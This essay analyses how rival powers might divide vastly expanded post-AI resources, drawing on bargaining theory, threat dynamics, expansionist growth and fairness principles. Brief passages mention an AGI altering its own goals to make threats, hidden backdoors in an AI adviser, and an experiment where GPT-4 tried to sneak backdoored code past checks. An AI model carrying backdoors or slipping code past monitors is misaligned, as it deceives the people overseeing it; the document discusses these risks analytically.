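Moorhouse and MacAskill describe one party that cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and another that doesn't. The second could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless it received some of the first party's resources. Unlike a trade, which benefits both sides, this threat would leave the first party worse off than if the second had never existed, whether the first gave in or refused.

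Linear powers are especially exposed to what happens far away. A government that wants to maximise happiness throughout the universe has to care about what happens in a distant galaxy, while one that wants only a good life for its own citizens can ignore it.

Even a small threat could do a lot of damage. Suppose a linear power holds half of all resources, and each unit its rival spends on something the power hates does ten times as much harm, by the power's standards, as one of the power's own units does good. The rival could cancel the value of the power's share by spending 5% of the total. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that many moral views give bad things more weight than good ones, and that some bad things may take fewer resources to make. If the powers carried out threats with even a small fraction of their resources, most of the future's value could be lost. Even if nobody carried out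 a threat, the more scrupulous powers might lose much of what they owned by giving in to the others.

Technology that makes promises more reliable could also make threats more convincing. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an advanced AI might change its own goals to help it bargain, make threats or resist blackmail. This would work only if others could see at least some of its goals. A law against threats might help, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that every party would agree to one, or that it would last.

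Pooling resources for a shared good creates another weakness, because anyone can threaten the whole group with something all its members hate. Forethought still expects the members to benefit overall, except perhaps those who care mostly about preventing the worst outcomes.

Threats also weaken the case for keeping an assured share. In the example where the rival spends 5% of the total on something the linear power hates, keeping half of everything would be worth no more to the linear power than an empty universe. Without the threat, it would need a 50% chance of winning to justify trying to seize everything. If it expected the rival to carry out the threat, a 33% chance would be enough, even if losing would leave it with nothing and the thing it hated would still exist.

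## Why the powers that expand fastest may come to dominate

An expansionist, meaning an actor that keeps acquiring resources however much it already has, could end up with nearly everything without threatening or attacking anyone. It would only have to keep growing after its neighbours were satisfied with what they had. Powers with linear values are the obvious candidates to become expansionists.

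Suppose an expansionist starts with 0.1% of all resources and grows by 10% a year, while restrained powers hold the other 99.9% and grow by 2%. Each year the ratio between them shifts by a factor of 1.10 ÷ 1.02, so the expansionist catches up after

ln(999) ÷ ln(1.10 ÷ 1.02) ≈ 91 years

| Years | Expansionist's share | Restrained powers' total wealth (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 30 | 1% | 1.8 |
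| 60 | 8.5% | 3.3 |
| 91 | about half | 6.1 |
| 120 | 90% | 10.8 |
| 152 | 99% | 20.3 |

Different saving habits are enough to produce this gap in growth. If capital earns 12.5% a year, a power that reinvests 80% of its income grows by 10%, and one that reinvests 16% grows by 2%.

The starting share matters little. An expansionist that began with one part in a million would need about 183 years, only twice as long. Total growth is also a poor guide, because it is just 2.008% in the first year, which makes the world look almost perfectly restrained. The outcome depends on whether the least satisfied power holds back. If each of ten powers independently had a 95% chance of being content with its share, the chance that all ten were content would be only 60%. With a hundred powers, it would be below 1%.

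The restrained powers get richer throughout, and nobody takes anything from them, but they can still be outcompeted. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, distinguishes two ways this can happen. A group can lose what it has and die out, or it can survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while its share of total wealth keeps falling. Bostrom doubts that the slower group could protect its property forever. Even if it could, he thinks the outcome would be a disaster, because resources that might have served worthwhile purposes would go into further growth. Once an expansionist owns 99% of everything, whatever the others conclude from the long reflection will apply only to the remaining 1%.

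A single leading country might pull ahead in the same way. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (Davidson, 2025), published by Forethought, argues that one nation might come to control more than 99% of world output without aggression or any breach of international norms. The essay sets aside whether other countries would use force to prevent this.

### Selection among the stars

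Growth of 10% a year can't go on forever. If the total in the example is the energy humanity uses now, the expansionist would need the Sun's whole output after about 390 years. After that, it could grow only as fast as its ships reached new stars.

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled the race that would follow. He assumed that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies choose their own strategies, and that an empty star system belongs to whoever lands first. Each colony uses local resources to build and launch "seeds", ships that found further colonies. If a colony launches N seeds and one in every A survives the journey, it founds N ÷ A new colonies while empty systems are still plentiful.

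If this ratio is above 1 at the front of the wave, colonists there have surplus resources. A group that uses part of its surplus to travel slightly faster will pull ahead, and its descendants will become the new front. This continues until the ratio falls to 1, when a colony puts so much into speed that only one of its seeds survives to found another colony. Over enough generations, a few colonists who want to expand this way are enough to produce this result, even if most of the first colonists did not.

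One of Hanson's results is more encouraging for the long reflection. In two versions of his model, colonists with the preferences that selection favours wait to launch until growth at home has slowed, because resources are worth more at home while they are multiplying quickly there. An AI boom might therefore delay even a very ambitious power's departure. But it would not slow the race inside the solar system, and a power that simply wanted to be first might leave anyway.

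*Space races* points to a weakness in the model. Hanson's ships make short hops, so selection has many generations to act on. If settlers travelled very long distances in one go, there would be few generations, and the values of whoever launched first would matter more than selection along the way. The model also assumes there are no property rights, but powers could establish them by treaty if they could enforce it. Hanson (2008) himself wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

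### Competition can change what people want

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming.

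Assadi also sees a weak point in premise 3 of the argument from abundance. He regards the sharply diminishing returns people get from more resources as a contingent fact about modern human psychology, which competition could change. Minds that never feel they have enough may acquire more resources and leave more successors than minds that are easily pleased, so a power that is satisfied when the long reflection begins could become insatiable by the end.

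Bostrom describes how far this might go. In one of his scenarios, digital minds hand more and more of their thinking to specialised software, because those that do everything themselves are less efficient. Eventually there may be a rich and complicated economy with nobody conscious in it. In another, the workers are conscious but do nothing but dull tasks, having lost the leisure, humour and friendship that no longer help them compete.

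These outcomes are far from certain. In a July 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, Joe Carlsmith points out that even a civilisation devoted to growth would need great intelligence to build spaceships and solve new problems. If any sufficiently intelligent mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, such a world would contain plenty of consciousness. Carlsmith still thinks unrestricted competition could plausibly turn out very badly.

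### How copying could bring back scarcity

Average incomes have risen for two centuries because the economy has grown faster than the population. Bostrom warns that digital minds could reverse this trend, since they could copy themselves almost instantly and the copies would need no childhood. Their numbers might double in days. If a single mind were copied and the total doubled daily, there would be more than 8 billion minds after 33 days, given enough computers to run them.

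Ten doublings of the population would cancel a thousandfold increase in wealth. Even if the economy doubled every month, a population that doubled every week would erase a thousandfold gain in wealth per person in about three months. A limited supply of computers would eventually slow the copying, but by then each copy might earn barely enough to pay for its own hardware. A government that guaranteed every copy an income would soon go bankrupt. Settling space would not solve the problem either, because the resources within reach would grow much more slowly than a population that kept doubling.

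A power could avoid this by limiting copying within its borders. But a neighbour that allowed copying might soon have billions of poor citizens and good reason to want more than its assured share. Keeping the limits could also put the power at a competitive disadvantage. Bostrom and colleagues warn that places that protect digital workers from exploitation could lose out to places that don't.

### Growing first and choosing later

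Satisfied powers could respond by growing as fast as the expansionist and deciding later how to use what they gain. Under what Carlsmith calls the strategy-stealing assumption, a power that wants to make people happy can follow the same plan as one that wants to make paperclips until each uses the resources it has gathered.

In the 91-year example, the restrained powers could start growing by 10% after 30 years and hold the expansionist to 1% of the total. If they waited 60 years, its share would reach 8.5%. They would have to cut their spending from 84% of income to 20%, but after a thousandfold expansion they would still be extremely well off. The faster people's wants are satisfied, the less this sacrifice matters to them.

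The handicap could be even smaller in space, because instructions to do something worthwhile on arrival need not add much weight to a probe. If they slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would fall only a hundredth of a light year behind over a journey of 10 billion light years.

Carlsmith worries most about what he calls locusts, which value growth and consumption for their own sake. Locusts might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy would destroy what they came for by copying that strategy. An agreement to slow down would help two paperclip makers, since both would rather not waste resources, but it would offer locusts nothing they want.

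How much this matters depends on whether settled galaxies are easy to defend. A reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at perhaps 80%, and estimated that leaving locusts alone would therefore lose about 20% of the future's value. This is one person's guess, but the reasoning seems sound. Assadi likewise notes that slower groups could compete hard until they were safe and then pursue what they really valued.

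The reply protects the satisfied powers' resources more than their restraint. To keep up, they would have to launch their probes as early as anyone else, and launching probes is one of the irreversible acts that the long reflection is meant to postpone. They could still put off deciding what the probes should eventually build. Bostrom suggests giving colonisers a fundamental desire to obey basic laws set at home, and delaying wide settlement until the technology for this is reliable, but a race would make it hard to delay.

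### Have markets and democracy already escaped this?

*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares such forecasts to Karl Marx's. Marx saw real dangers in industrial capitalism, including falling wages and the concentration of wealth, and concluded that it was heading for a crisis. Instead, wages rose and democracies built welfare states. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early leads in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its world market today.

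This is a good reason to distrust any forecast that simply extends a growth rate for a century. Rivals copy successful methods, resources change hands through trade, and high prices encourage people to invent substitutes. But the comparison is less reassuring for rival powers, because the American government was able to break up Standard Oil, while an expansionist state would have no government above it. Goldstein and Salib themselves imagine large regions of space agreeing on constitutional ground rules, but someone would have to enforce them.

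They also accept that consumption per person may not be astronomically higher than today if the population keeps growing. To keep people from buying elections by creating AI voters, they suggest capping the AI share of the vote or limiting AI reproduction. A treaty that divided resources by population would similarly tempt governments to enlarge their populations.

They object to the long reflection itself because growth of just 3% a year multiplies output about 360-fold in 200 years. A society that wanted to finish reflecting before such changes arrived would have to block even modest growth. If only some powers did so, they would give the others a head start.

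### How much enforcement the satisfied still need

Assadi lists three things that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, and a strong advantage for defence. Without a world government or a strong advantage for defence, satisfied powers would have to act together against an expansionist power.

They would not need to eliminate the expansionist. Bostrom notes that many agents with no interest in a good life could be harmless or even useful, and that the danger comes from those that leave less room for others. He suggests taxes as a gentler alternative to bans. In the example, a yearly tax of 7.3% on the expansionist's holdings would cancel its growth advantage. A cap on its share of unclaimed resources might serve the same purpose.

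Either measure has to be backed by force or a severe embargo, and the number of powers needed rises quickly. Suppose the restrained side consists of ten equal powers, everyone arms in proportion to wealth, and a side with nine times its rival's weapons has a 90% chance of winning. After 30 years, any one of the ten could fight the expansionist alone with that chance of winning. After 60 years it would take nine of them, and from year 63 even all ten together would have less than a 90% chance. Acting early requires far fewer powers, provided the others can tell by then which power is an expansionist.

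People sometimes enforce limits on one another without an outside authority. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them, moved along by one each day and did the monitoring themselves. Rival powers would have a harder task, because one that exceeded its limits might become too strong for the rest to punish, which was not a risk with a fisher who took an extra spot for one season.

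If an alliance could do this, restraint would no longer be purely voluntary. The alliance would amount to a singleton, and Bostrom argues that it would also have to stop expansionists from arising within it. Carlsmith warns that the power to stop competitors early could lead to tyranny or stagnation, and established powers might use it against any newcomer that threatened their position.

### Why satisfied powers may act too late

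Premise 4 of the argument from abundance is that other powers will resist a grab for resources. Premise 3 makes this less likely, because powers that gain little from extra resources also lose little when another power takes them.

The caution that keeps a power from attempting a grab can also keep it from opposing one. Suppose a power has 0.5 units today and 500 after a thousandfold expansion, and its utility from holding x units is 1 − 0.5/x. If it stopped an expansionist from claiming another 500 units and took them itself, its utility would rise from 0.999 to 0.9995. It would not fight for that gain if the chance of a defeat that left it with 0.5 units were more than about 1 in 2,000.

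It would fight much more readily to defend its own 500 units. In the example, though, the expansionist may not be strong enough to threaten them for decades. A government that discounts the future by 3% a year gives a loss 91 years away only about 7% of the weight of a loss today. Each satisfied power would also prefer the others to bear the burden of acting, a free-rider problem that Bostrom expects among individuals too. Powers that expected the alliance to fail might abandon restraint long before any expansionist overtook them.

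The obvious remedy is to agree on the response in advance, before comfort sets in. Assadi discusses deposits that a power would forfeit if it broke a treaty, and "treaty bots", machines that rivals would build together to enforce an agreement automatically. The rivals would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the machines, which could be hard. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write innocent-looking software for checking nuclear warheads in a disarmament scheme, and the winning program could pass an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead.

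## Disagreement over how much there is and how to divide it

A treaty against expansionists would have to specify how much each power may take. Even powers that would all be content with a fair share can disagree about what is fair, and the dispute could lead to war.

### Why some division is better than fighting

Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because wars are destructive, both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division a war would produce. Explaining a war therefore requires showing why the two sides failed to find a bargain that both preferred to fighting, not only that a state expected to gain from attacking.

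Fearon argues that the lack of a higher authority doesn't fully explain why states fight. Two states that would both lose by fighting have a reason to settle even if no one polices them. The lack of a world government therefore doesn't rule out voluntary restraint, though it may make bargains harder to keep.

Fearon gives the example of two people who can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. Alternatively, each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. In general, if state A wins with probability p and the costs of war are c₁ for A and c₂ for its rival, the bargaining range for A's share runs from

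p − c₁ to p + c₂

The losses from conflict are expressed here as fractions of what is at stake. The result assumes that the states can divide the prize as finely as they like and that neither enjoys gambling for its own sake. A power with convex values, meaning that each additional share is worth more to it than the last, might refuse every division.

### What happens to the range as the total grows

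If two equal, risk-neutral powers each have an even chance of winning a total T in a war, and each would lose a fixed amount c by fighting, then each can expect T/2 − c from war. Both would therefore accept any division that gives each side between 1/2 − c/T and 1/2 + c/T of the total.

With costs of 5 each and a total of 100, the range is 45% to 55%. If the total is 100,000, the range shrinks to between 49.995% and 50.005%, because it is still 10 units wide but those units are a much smaller share of the total. The earlier range of 40% to 60%, for a war that destroys a fifth of the total, stays the same however large the total is.

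The better assumption depends on where the powers fight and what they want. A war on Earth might ruin cities and armies but leave distant stars untouched, so a power with linear values would see its losses from the war as close to a fixed amount. For such powers, abundance would make a peaceful division harder to find.

Diminishing returns reverse this result. In the earlier logarithmic example, where a winner gets K and a loser keeps 0.5, fighting at even odds has an expected utility of

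½ ln K + ½ ln 0.5 = ln √(K/2)

Suppose each power values wealth logarithmically, and a fight gives it an even chance of ending up with the whole future total, K, or with 0.5, where today's total is 1. Fighting is then worth ½ ln(K) + ½ ln(0.5), while a peaceful share s of the total is worth ln(sK). Setting the two equal gives a minimum acceptable share of 1/√(2K), or about 2.2% when K is 1,000. Both powers would therefore accept any split that gives each of them between 2.2% and 97.8%. If the total grew only 1.5-fold and the winner left the loser its 0.5, the range would be 47% to 53%.

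Much of this room for agreement disappears after the boom ends. If a loser would then keep a tenth of its holdings, the minimum share is 22%, no matter how large K is.

### Why a wide range does not settle the terms

A wide bargaining range leaves a lot to argue about. At thousandfold growth, the best acceptable share for a logarithmic power is about 44 times the worst, or more than five doublings. Both powers would accept any split in the range rather than fight, but each may wait for the other to give way.

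Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models this as a contest of endurance. Two states must choose between two deals, one better for each of them. Until one concedes, both go without the benefits of an agreement. Afterwards, each could still cheat, and the threat of retaliation has to keep the deal going. If neither concedes at the outset, the expected delay is

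(x − y) ÷ (r · [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here x and y are what the first state would get each year from its better and worse deals, while the second state would get 1 − x or 1 − y. The yearly costs of having no agreement are c₁ and c₂, and r is the rate at which the states discount the future. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one, r is 10% a year, and the average delay is one year. If r were 1%, the average delay would be ten years.

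States that care more about the future hold out longer for a better deal, because that deal is worth more to them and another year's wait matters less. Governments dividing the stars forever would have about as much reason to hold out as anyone could. This complicates Drexler's argument, because long horizons make powers more willing to haggle as well as less willing to risk a grab.

Drexler's essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* claims that a thousandfold expansion would also reduce concern over competing notions of fairness. We can test this with Fearon's model. Suppose two equal powers are each holding out for 80% of the total, both discount the future by 3% a year, and each has only today's holdings until they agree. With linear utility, the expected delay is about 50 years, however large the expansion. With logarithmic utility, it is just under four years for a thousandfold expansion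 and about 14 months for a billionfold one. Drexler's claim therefore holds for powers with diminishing returns but not for those with linear utility. Even with diminishing returns, the delay would be longer if AI made both sides rich without an agreement, since they would lose less by waiting.

The model allows only two deals, which Fearon considers its most restrictive assumption. If the states could propose any split and knew each other's costs, standard bargaining models predict that they would agree immediately. If the costs are secret, agreement can still be delayed, because a state that can hold out may have to prove it by waiting. In a version of the model with secret costs, the average delay is about 1.08/r, where r is the discount rate, or 36 years at a rate of 3%.

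Studies of real negotiations provide some support. Fearon cites research on trade, finance and arms control in which governments got stuck more often over who would make concessions than over fears of cheating. But governments rarely begin serious talks when they expect the other side to cheat, so studies of these talks will tend to miss cases where that fear prevented a deal.

Slow negotiations need not harm the long reflection. If everyone leaves distant space alone during the talks, the powers have in effect agreed to wait. The danger is that they might race for territory in the meantime, either to improve their bargaining position or because they expect the talks to fail.

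### Different estimates of the total

Powers may also disagree about how much there is to divide. Suppose one believes that the resources within reach come to 1,000 units, while its rival has better telescopes and knows that they come to 3,000. The rival offers 500, which looks like half but is a sixth. If the first power values resources linearly and a war would destroy only a fifth of the total, it would rather fight than keep to the deal once it learns the truth.

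The better-informed power has reason to understate the total. Its rival knows this, so it may reject even an honest offer. Similarly, a state that wants a particular region has reason to call it worthless.

Governments might also hide how much growth they expect. In the logarithmic example, a government that expected the total to grow only 1.5-fold would hold out for 47%, while one that expected thousandfold growth would accept 2.2%. A government could therefore get better terms by appearing to expect little growth from AI. This incentive works against the open, shared expectation of abundance that Drexler wants, although public forecasts would make the pretence less convincing.

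### When both sides expect to win

Sometimes each side thinks it would probably win a war, and Fearon shows how this can eliminate the bargaining range. If each person in the $100 example is certain of winning a fight that costs $20, neither will accept less than $80.

The table shows how much mutual optimism each of the earlier cases could withstand. The last column gives the break-even probability for a power offered an equal split.

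| Case | Minimum share at even odds | Highest confidence compatible with an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, total 100, costs of 5 each | 45% | 55% |
| Linear, total 100,000, costs of 5 each | 49.995% | 50.005% |
| Linear, war destroys a fifth | 40% | 62.5% |
| Logarithmic, before thousandfold growth | 2.2% | 91% |
| Logarithmic, after the boom, loser keeps a tenth | 22% | 77% |

The wide margin for error that expected growth gives logarithmic powers is one of the best points in favour of the argument from abundance.

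Fearon argues that two fully rational states with the same information should agree on their chances of winning a war, so a lasting disagreement must come from private information. He accepts that real leaders also make mistakes. Both sides could avoid a pointless war by revealing what they know, but they have reasons to bluff about their strength or to hide it.

His example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had good intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it announced this. A power with a secret advantage in AI could face a similar problem. If its advantage were a way into its rival's computer networks, demonstrating it would convince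 the rival but also help the rival close it.

Even when both sides agree on the odds of winning, war can break out if one side keeps secret the smallest share it would accept. Suppose a power with linear utility can expect 40% of the total from fighting. It thinks there is a two-in-three chance that its rival would accept 40% and a one-in-three chance that the rival would insist on 49%. It can safely demand 51%, since the rival would accept 49% in either case. But demanding 60% would bring it about 53% on average, even with the one-in-three chance of war, so it demands 60%. A power with the logarithmic utility of the thousandfold example would demand 51%, because it would find war far worse than either share.

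*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why one particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin landed heads. Many disputes over shares could therefore end peacefully even if the powers kept their secrets.

### Prizes that are hard to split

In every calculation so far, the powers can divide the total like money. Sole control of a decisive technology, such as an AI system that could disable every rival's weapons, seems impossible to divide this way, because sharing it would end the monopoly.

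Fearon doubts that many disputes are truly indivisible. States can compensate one another with money, territory or concessions on other issues. They could also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have reportedly done to allocate construction contracts. When France and Prussia quarrelled over which prince should have the Spanish throne, the two candidates could in theory have alternated, and only custom and domestic politics made this unthinkable.

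A lottery for the decisive technology would be better for both sides than a war. If they were equally strong and a war would destroy a fifth of the total, a linear power could expect 50% from a fair draw and only 40% from fighting. But the loser of the draw would have nothing, so it would do better to fight. The winner could promise the loser a generous payment, but nobody could make the winner pay once it had the technology. This supports Powell (2006), who argues that indivisible prizes are really a problem of commitment, because the powers can easily find a fair arrangement but can't be sure that everyone will stick to it.

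### Fair by whose standard?

Obvious principles of fairness give very different results. Suppose the United States, China and India were the only powers dividing the future. They have roughly 0.35, 1.4 and 1.5 billion people. In April 2026, according to Upstox, the International Monetary Fund estimated their yearly output at $32.4 trillion, $20.9 trillion and $4.2 trillion.

| Principle | United States | China | India |
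|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per state | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Equal shares per person | 11% | 43% | 46% |
| Shares by current output | 56% | 36% | 7% |

China has the least at stake in the choice of principle, since its share stays between 33% and 43%, while the American and Indian shares each vary more than fivefold. Each government could sincerely defend the principle that suits it best, because democracies usually go by population and shareholders usually divide gains according to what each contributed.

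Large enough growth would ease the dispute, because nobody would have to become poorer to satisfy anyone's idea of fairness. If the total grew only 1.5-fold, dividing it equally per person would leave the United States with less than a third of its present output. If it grew a thousandfold, the same division would make the United States about 190 times richer. But the United States would still get five times as much if the total were divided by output instead of population, and a linear government would care about that difference as much as ever.

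Even if rival powers agreed to divide the solar system by economic output, they could still disagree about how to measure it. StatisticsTimes (2026) puts American output $11.2 trillion ahead of China's in 2026 at market exchange rates, but puts China's $11.7 trillion ahead after adjusting for differences in prices. Exchange rates can also shift without any real change in production. Asia News Network's *India slips to sixth-largest economy in IMF list* (2026) attributes India's fall in the rankings to currency movements rather than any structural weakness. A treaty that used such figures would have to specify the formula and the date.

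Tomasik expects power to matter more than any of these principles. No side will accept less than it could expect from fighting, so a compromise has to reflect each side's odds of winning. If the deep ecologists in the earlier example had an 80% chance of defeating the animal welfarists, they could expect 80 points without a deal, and the welfarists 20. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard method, picks the compromise with the highest product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. Here it gives the ecologists 88 points and the welfarists 34.

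A strong power would find it hardest to reject a division based on each side's odds of winning, but optimistic rivals disagree about those odds. Such a division also rewards any power that arms itself before the talks. A power that expects to grow has reason to wait rather than accept a share based on today's odds. Tomasik compares such a power to a young company deciding whether to sell. Waiting can be a mistake. Groupon turned down a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012. Still, India's government might reasonably refuse a 7% share of the future based on its output in 2026.

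### AI agents with different ideas of fairness

The powers may hand much of the bargaining to AI systems, which could end up in the same dispute. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied this with simple learning programs in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. They define normative disagreement as a conflict over which principle to use when choosing among outcomes that benefit everyone.

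In their simplest bargaining game, two agents repeatedly choose between two options. If both choose the first, one gets 4 points and the other gets 1. If both choose the second, each gets 2. If their choices differ, neither gets anything. An agent that wants the highest total prefers the first option, while one that wants to help whoever is worse off prefers the second. Letting a shared coin toss decide between the options gives the highest product of average payoffs, 3 × 1.5. Neither agent gains from a mismatch, so any failure comes from disagreement rather than greed.

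The researchers also used a more complicated game in which two agents collect coins on a grid. The agents must pick up some coins together, which benefits one of them more, but the other can sometimes make up the difference by taking another coin alone. For comparison, the researchers included two games with a single obvious way to cooperate. They trained agents separately and then paired them up.

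Separately trained agents usually cooperated in the comparison games. In the bargaining games, when both followed the same principle, they did slightly worse than agents trained together, and when they followed different principles, they did much worse. In the bargaining version of the coin game, a score of 1 means the best possible result by one of the principles, and 0 means cooperation failed completely. Two agents that aimed for the highest total scored 0.82. When one of them faced an agent that also valued equality, the score fell to 0.12. With the roles reversed, it was 0.92, perhaps because the agent that stood to gain from more equality was no longer the one holding out for it.

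Some agents mistook a different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it. Stastny and colleagues therefore built an agent that first checked whether its partner was following another acceptable principle and, if so, chose its own principle again. Making one of the two agents flexible raised the score of 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which one was flexible.

The drawback is that a flexible agent ends up following whatever principle a stubborn one insists on. The researchers show that this trade-off remains even if the agents can communicate. Each power would therefore like its rival's negotiator to be flexible and its own to be stubborn, and if both negotiators were stubborn, the talks could fail.

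These were small programs playing games with known payoffs, so the exact scores are weak evidence of what advanced AI negotiators would do. The result still matters because the agents failed to agree even without greed, secrets or any wish to dominate. Two governments could likewise build AI systems that were fair by their own standards and find that the systems could not agree.

### Agreements that do not require knowing the total

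The powers could promise each other percentages instead of amounts. Suppose they expect 1,000 units and promise one power a fixed 500, with the rest going to the other. If the total turns out to be 600, the second power gets only 17%. If it turns out to be 100,000, the first gets only 0.5%. In either case, a linear power left with the small share would rather fight if it could expect 40% from a war. It would not if they had agreed to split the total 50–50.

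Rival powers can agree to divide resources by percentage without knowing the total, but they still have to agree on a principle for setting the percentages and on what the percentages measure. Half of the stars is not the same as half of the energy, because stars differ enormously in brightness. A nearby star is also worth more than a distant one to a power that wants to use it soon.

Terms that adjust as the total becomes known can do better. For example, the three countries in the table could divide everything up to ten times their present combined output in proportion to what each produces now, and everything beyond that in proportion to population. If the boom were only tenfold, the United States would become ten times richer, whereas dividing everything by population would leave it not quite twice as rich. If the boom were a thousandfold, it would get 11.2% of the total, compared with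 10.8% if everything were divided by population. The others would therefore be insuring the United States against a disappointing boom, and would give up very little of their share if the boom were large.

That might persuade an American government with sharply diminishing returns, but one with linear returns would refuse because it would be giving up most of its 56%. The powers would also need a trusted way to measure the total, since a country that benefited from a small total would have reason to hide what it found. Some bargaining rules also handle growth badly. Stastny and colleagues note that under the Nash solution, an increase in what is available can leave someone worse off, so a power might even hope that a discovery would fail.

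States could also divide only nearby resources and postpone dividing the rest. Surveys of the solar system could settle many disputes about what it contains, and leaving the stars undivided would suit the long reflection. Fearon's model also suggests that states agree sooner when the benefits of an agreement won't last as long, because they have less to gain by holding out.

But whoever gets more of the solar system will be in a stronger position when the powers divide the stars. If two powers split the solar system 60–40 and armed in proportion to their wealth, the contest formula used for civil wars would give the richer one a 60% to 69% chance of winning a later war, depending on how decisive weapons were. Knowing this, the powers would bargain over the planets almost as hard as if they were already dividing the galaxies. Postponing the division of the stars helps most if strong defences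 prevent an early lead from turning into a later conquest, or if nobody yet knows who will lead.

### AI advisers that both sides can check

Better advice could clear up many of the factual disputes. Elsewhere in the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman imagines AI systems trained to make accurate predictions and tested for honesty. If rivals each built their own and got the same answer, they would have good reason to trust it, much as scientists of different religions agree on the age of the dinosaurs. Such systems could estimate the contents of the asteroid belt or the likely damage from a war. An overconfident government might also learn from them that it would probably lose.

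Shulman thinks this would be fairly easy once the technology was mature and everyone could build it. It would be much harder in the early years, when one power might be well ahead. The leader would not want to hand over its best model, because the model would be a large part of its bargaining power. The other side would have to worry about a backdoor in the model, a hidden instruction that changes its behaviour when someone supplies a secret signal. Even a careful inspection of the code and training data might miss one.

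As a partial answer, Shulman suggests that the weaker side use its own, less capable models to cross-examine the stronger side's model, because checking an argument is often easier than finding it. The stronger model would have to show its evidence, keep its answers consistent and announce its predictions before each experiment. With good enough rules, telling the truth might be its only way to win the argument. Shulman mentions an early experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which GPT-4 tried to get programs containing backdoors past various checks. The checks helped but did not catch everything.

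An adviser could reduce mutual optimism only if it had access to the relevant secrets. A government hiding a weapon from its rival would probably hide it from a shared adviser too. The powers could try to build a system that took in both sides' secrets and revealed only the odds, but each would have to trust it with the plans it most wanted to protect.

Agreement about the facts would not settle who should give way either. In the main version of Fearon's model, the two states know everything about each other's costs and can still hold out for years. An honest adviser could tell the United States and India exactly how much each would gain under every principle in the table, but each government might then ask how long it could hold out.

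## Agreeing on shares before anyone knows who will lead

The United States and India each know their own population and output, so each can tell which rule for dividing the future would suit it, but neither knows how much it will gain from advanced AI. Until they find out, rivals have a selfish reason to agree on shares, because any of them might fall behind.

### Insurance against losing the race

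Bostrom and colleagues base this argument on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. With advanced AI, that ignorance is partly real, since nobody is sure who will build it, where or when. Anyone who benefits less from each extra dollar as they get richer should therefore welcome a scheme that passes some of the winner's gains to everyone else.

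Suppose two parties each have an even chance of leading, and the total will grow to 1,000 units. Without an agreement, the leader ends up with 990 units and the other party with 10, even if neither attacks. A party with logarithmic utility would value that gamble the same as a guaranteed 99.5 units or so (√(990 × 10)). An agreement to split the total equally would guarantee it 500.

| Leader pays the other party | Final holdings | Value beforehand, logarithmic utility | Value beforehand, linear utility |
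|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 990 and 10 | 99.5 | 500 |
| 10 | 980 and 20 | 140 | 500 |
| 100 | 890 and 110 | 313 | 500 |
| 490 | 500 and 500 | 500 | 500 |

A party with linear utility gains nothing from the insurance. For the party with logarithmic utility, a fairly small promised payment of 100 units provides 71% of the extra utility that an equal split would.

A cautious investor would normally guard against this kind of risk by owning a little of everything. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that this would work here. Outsiders can't buy shares in a secret start-up or in some national economies, and a new industry might gain most of its value before they noticed it. A country that depends heavily on one industry can't quickly switch to another. An agreement to share would cover losses that can't be avoided by diversifying.

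The agreement becomes harder to reach as a leader emerges. In the example, a party with logarithmic utility prefers an equal split until it is about 85% sure of leading. At 90%, it would insist on at least 62.5% of the total, while its rival would settle for less than 2%. They could still make a deal, but the trailing party would get worse terms than it could have had earlier.

Bostrom and colleagues also give a reason for sharing that would still apply once it was clear who would lead. The builders of superintelligence would expose everyone to some risk of disaster, including a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI, so fairness requires that she get some of the benefit if things go well. This is a good argument, but it will persuade only a leader who cares about fairness.

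### Why 0.1% can matter more than 10%

Bostrom and colleagues call a future "epsilon-magnanimous" if it satisfies a wide range of resource-satiable values as soon as doing so takes only a minute fraction of all resources (epsilon is the mathematical symbol for a tiny positive quantity). Resource-satiable values here are ones that people would object to mainly because of the resources they require, such as a decent income for everyone, help for wild animals, or someone's artistic project.

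Their example is a state so rich that 0.1% of its output could end poverty and give everyone in the world an excellent life. Giving 10% instead of 1% might add little. A poor state, by contrast, would achieve little more by giving 0.1% than by giving nothing.

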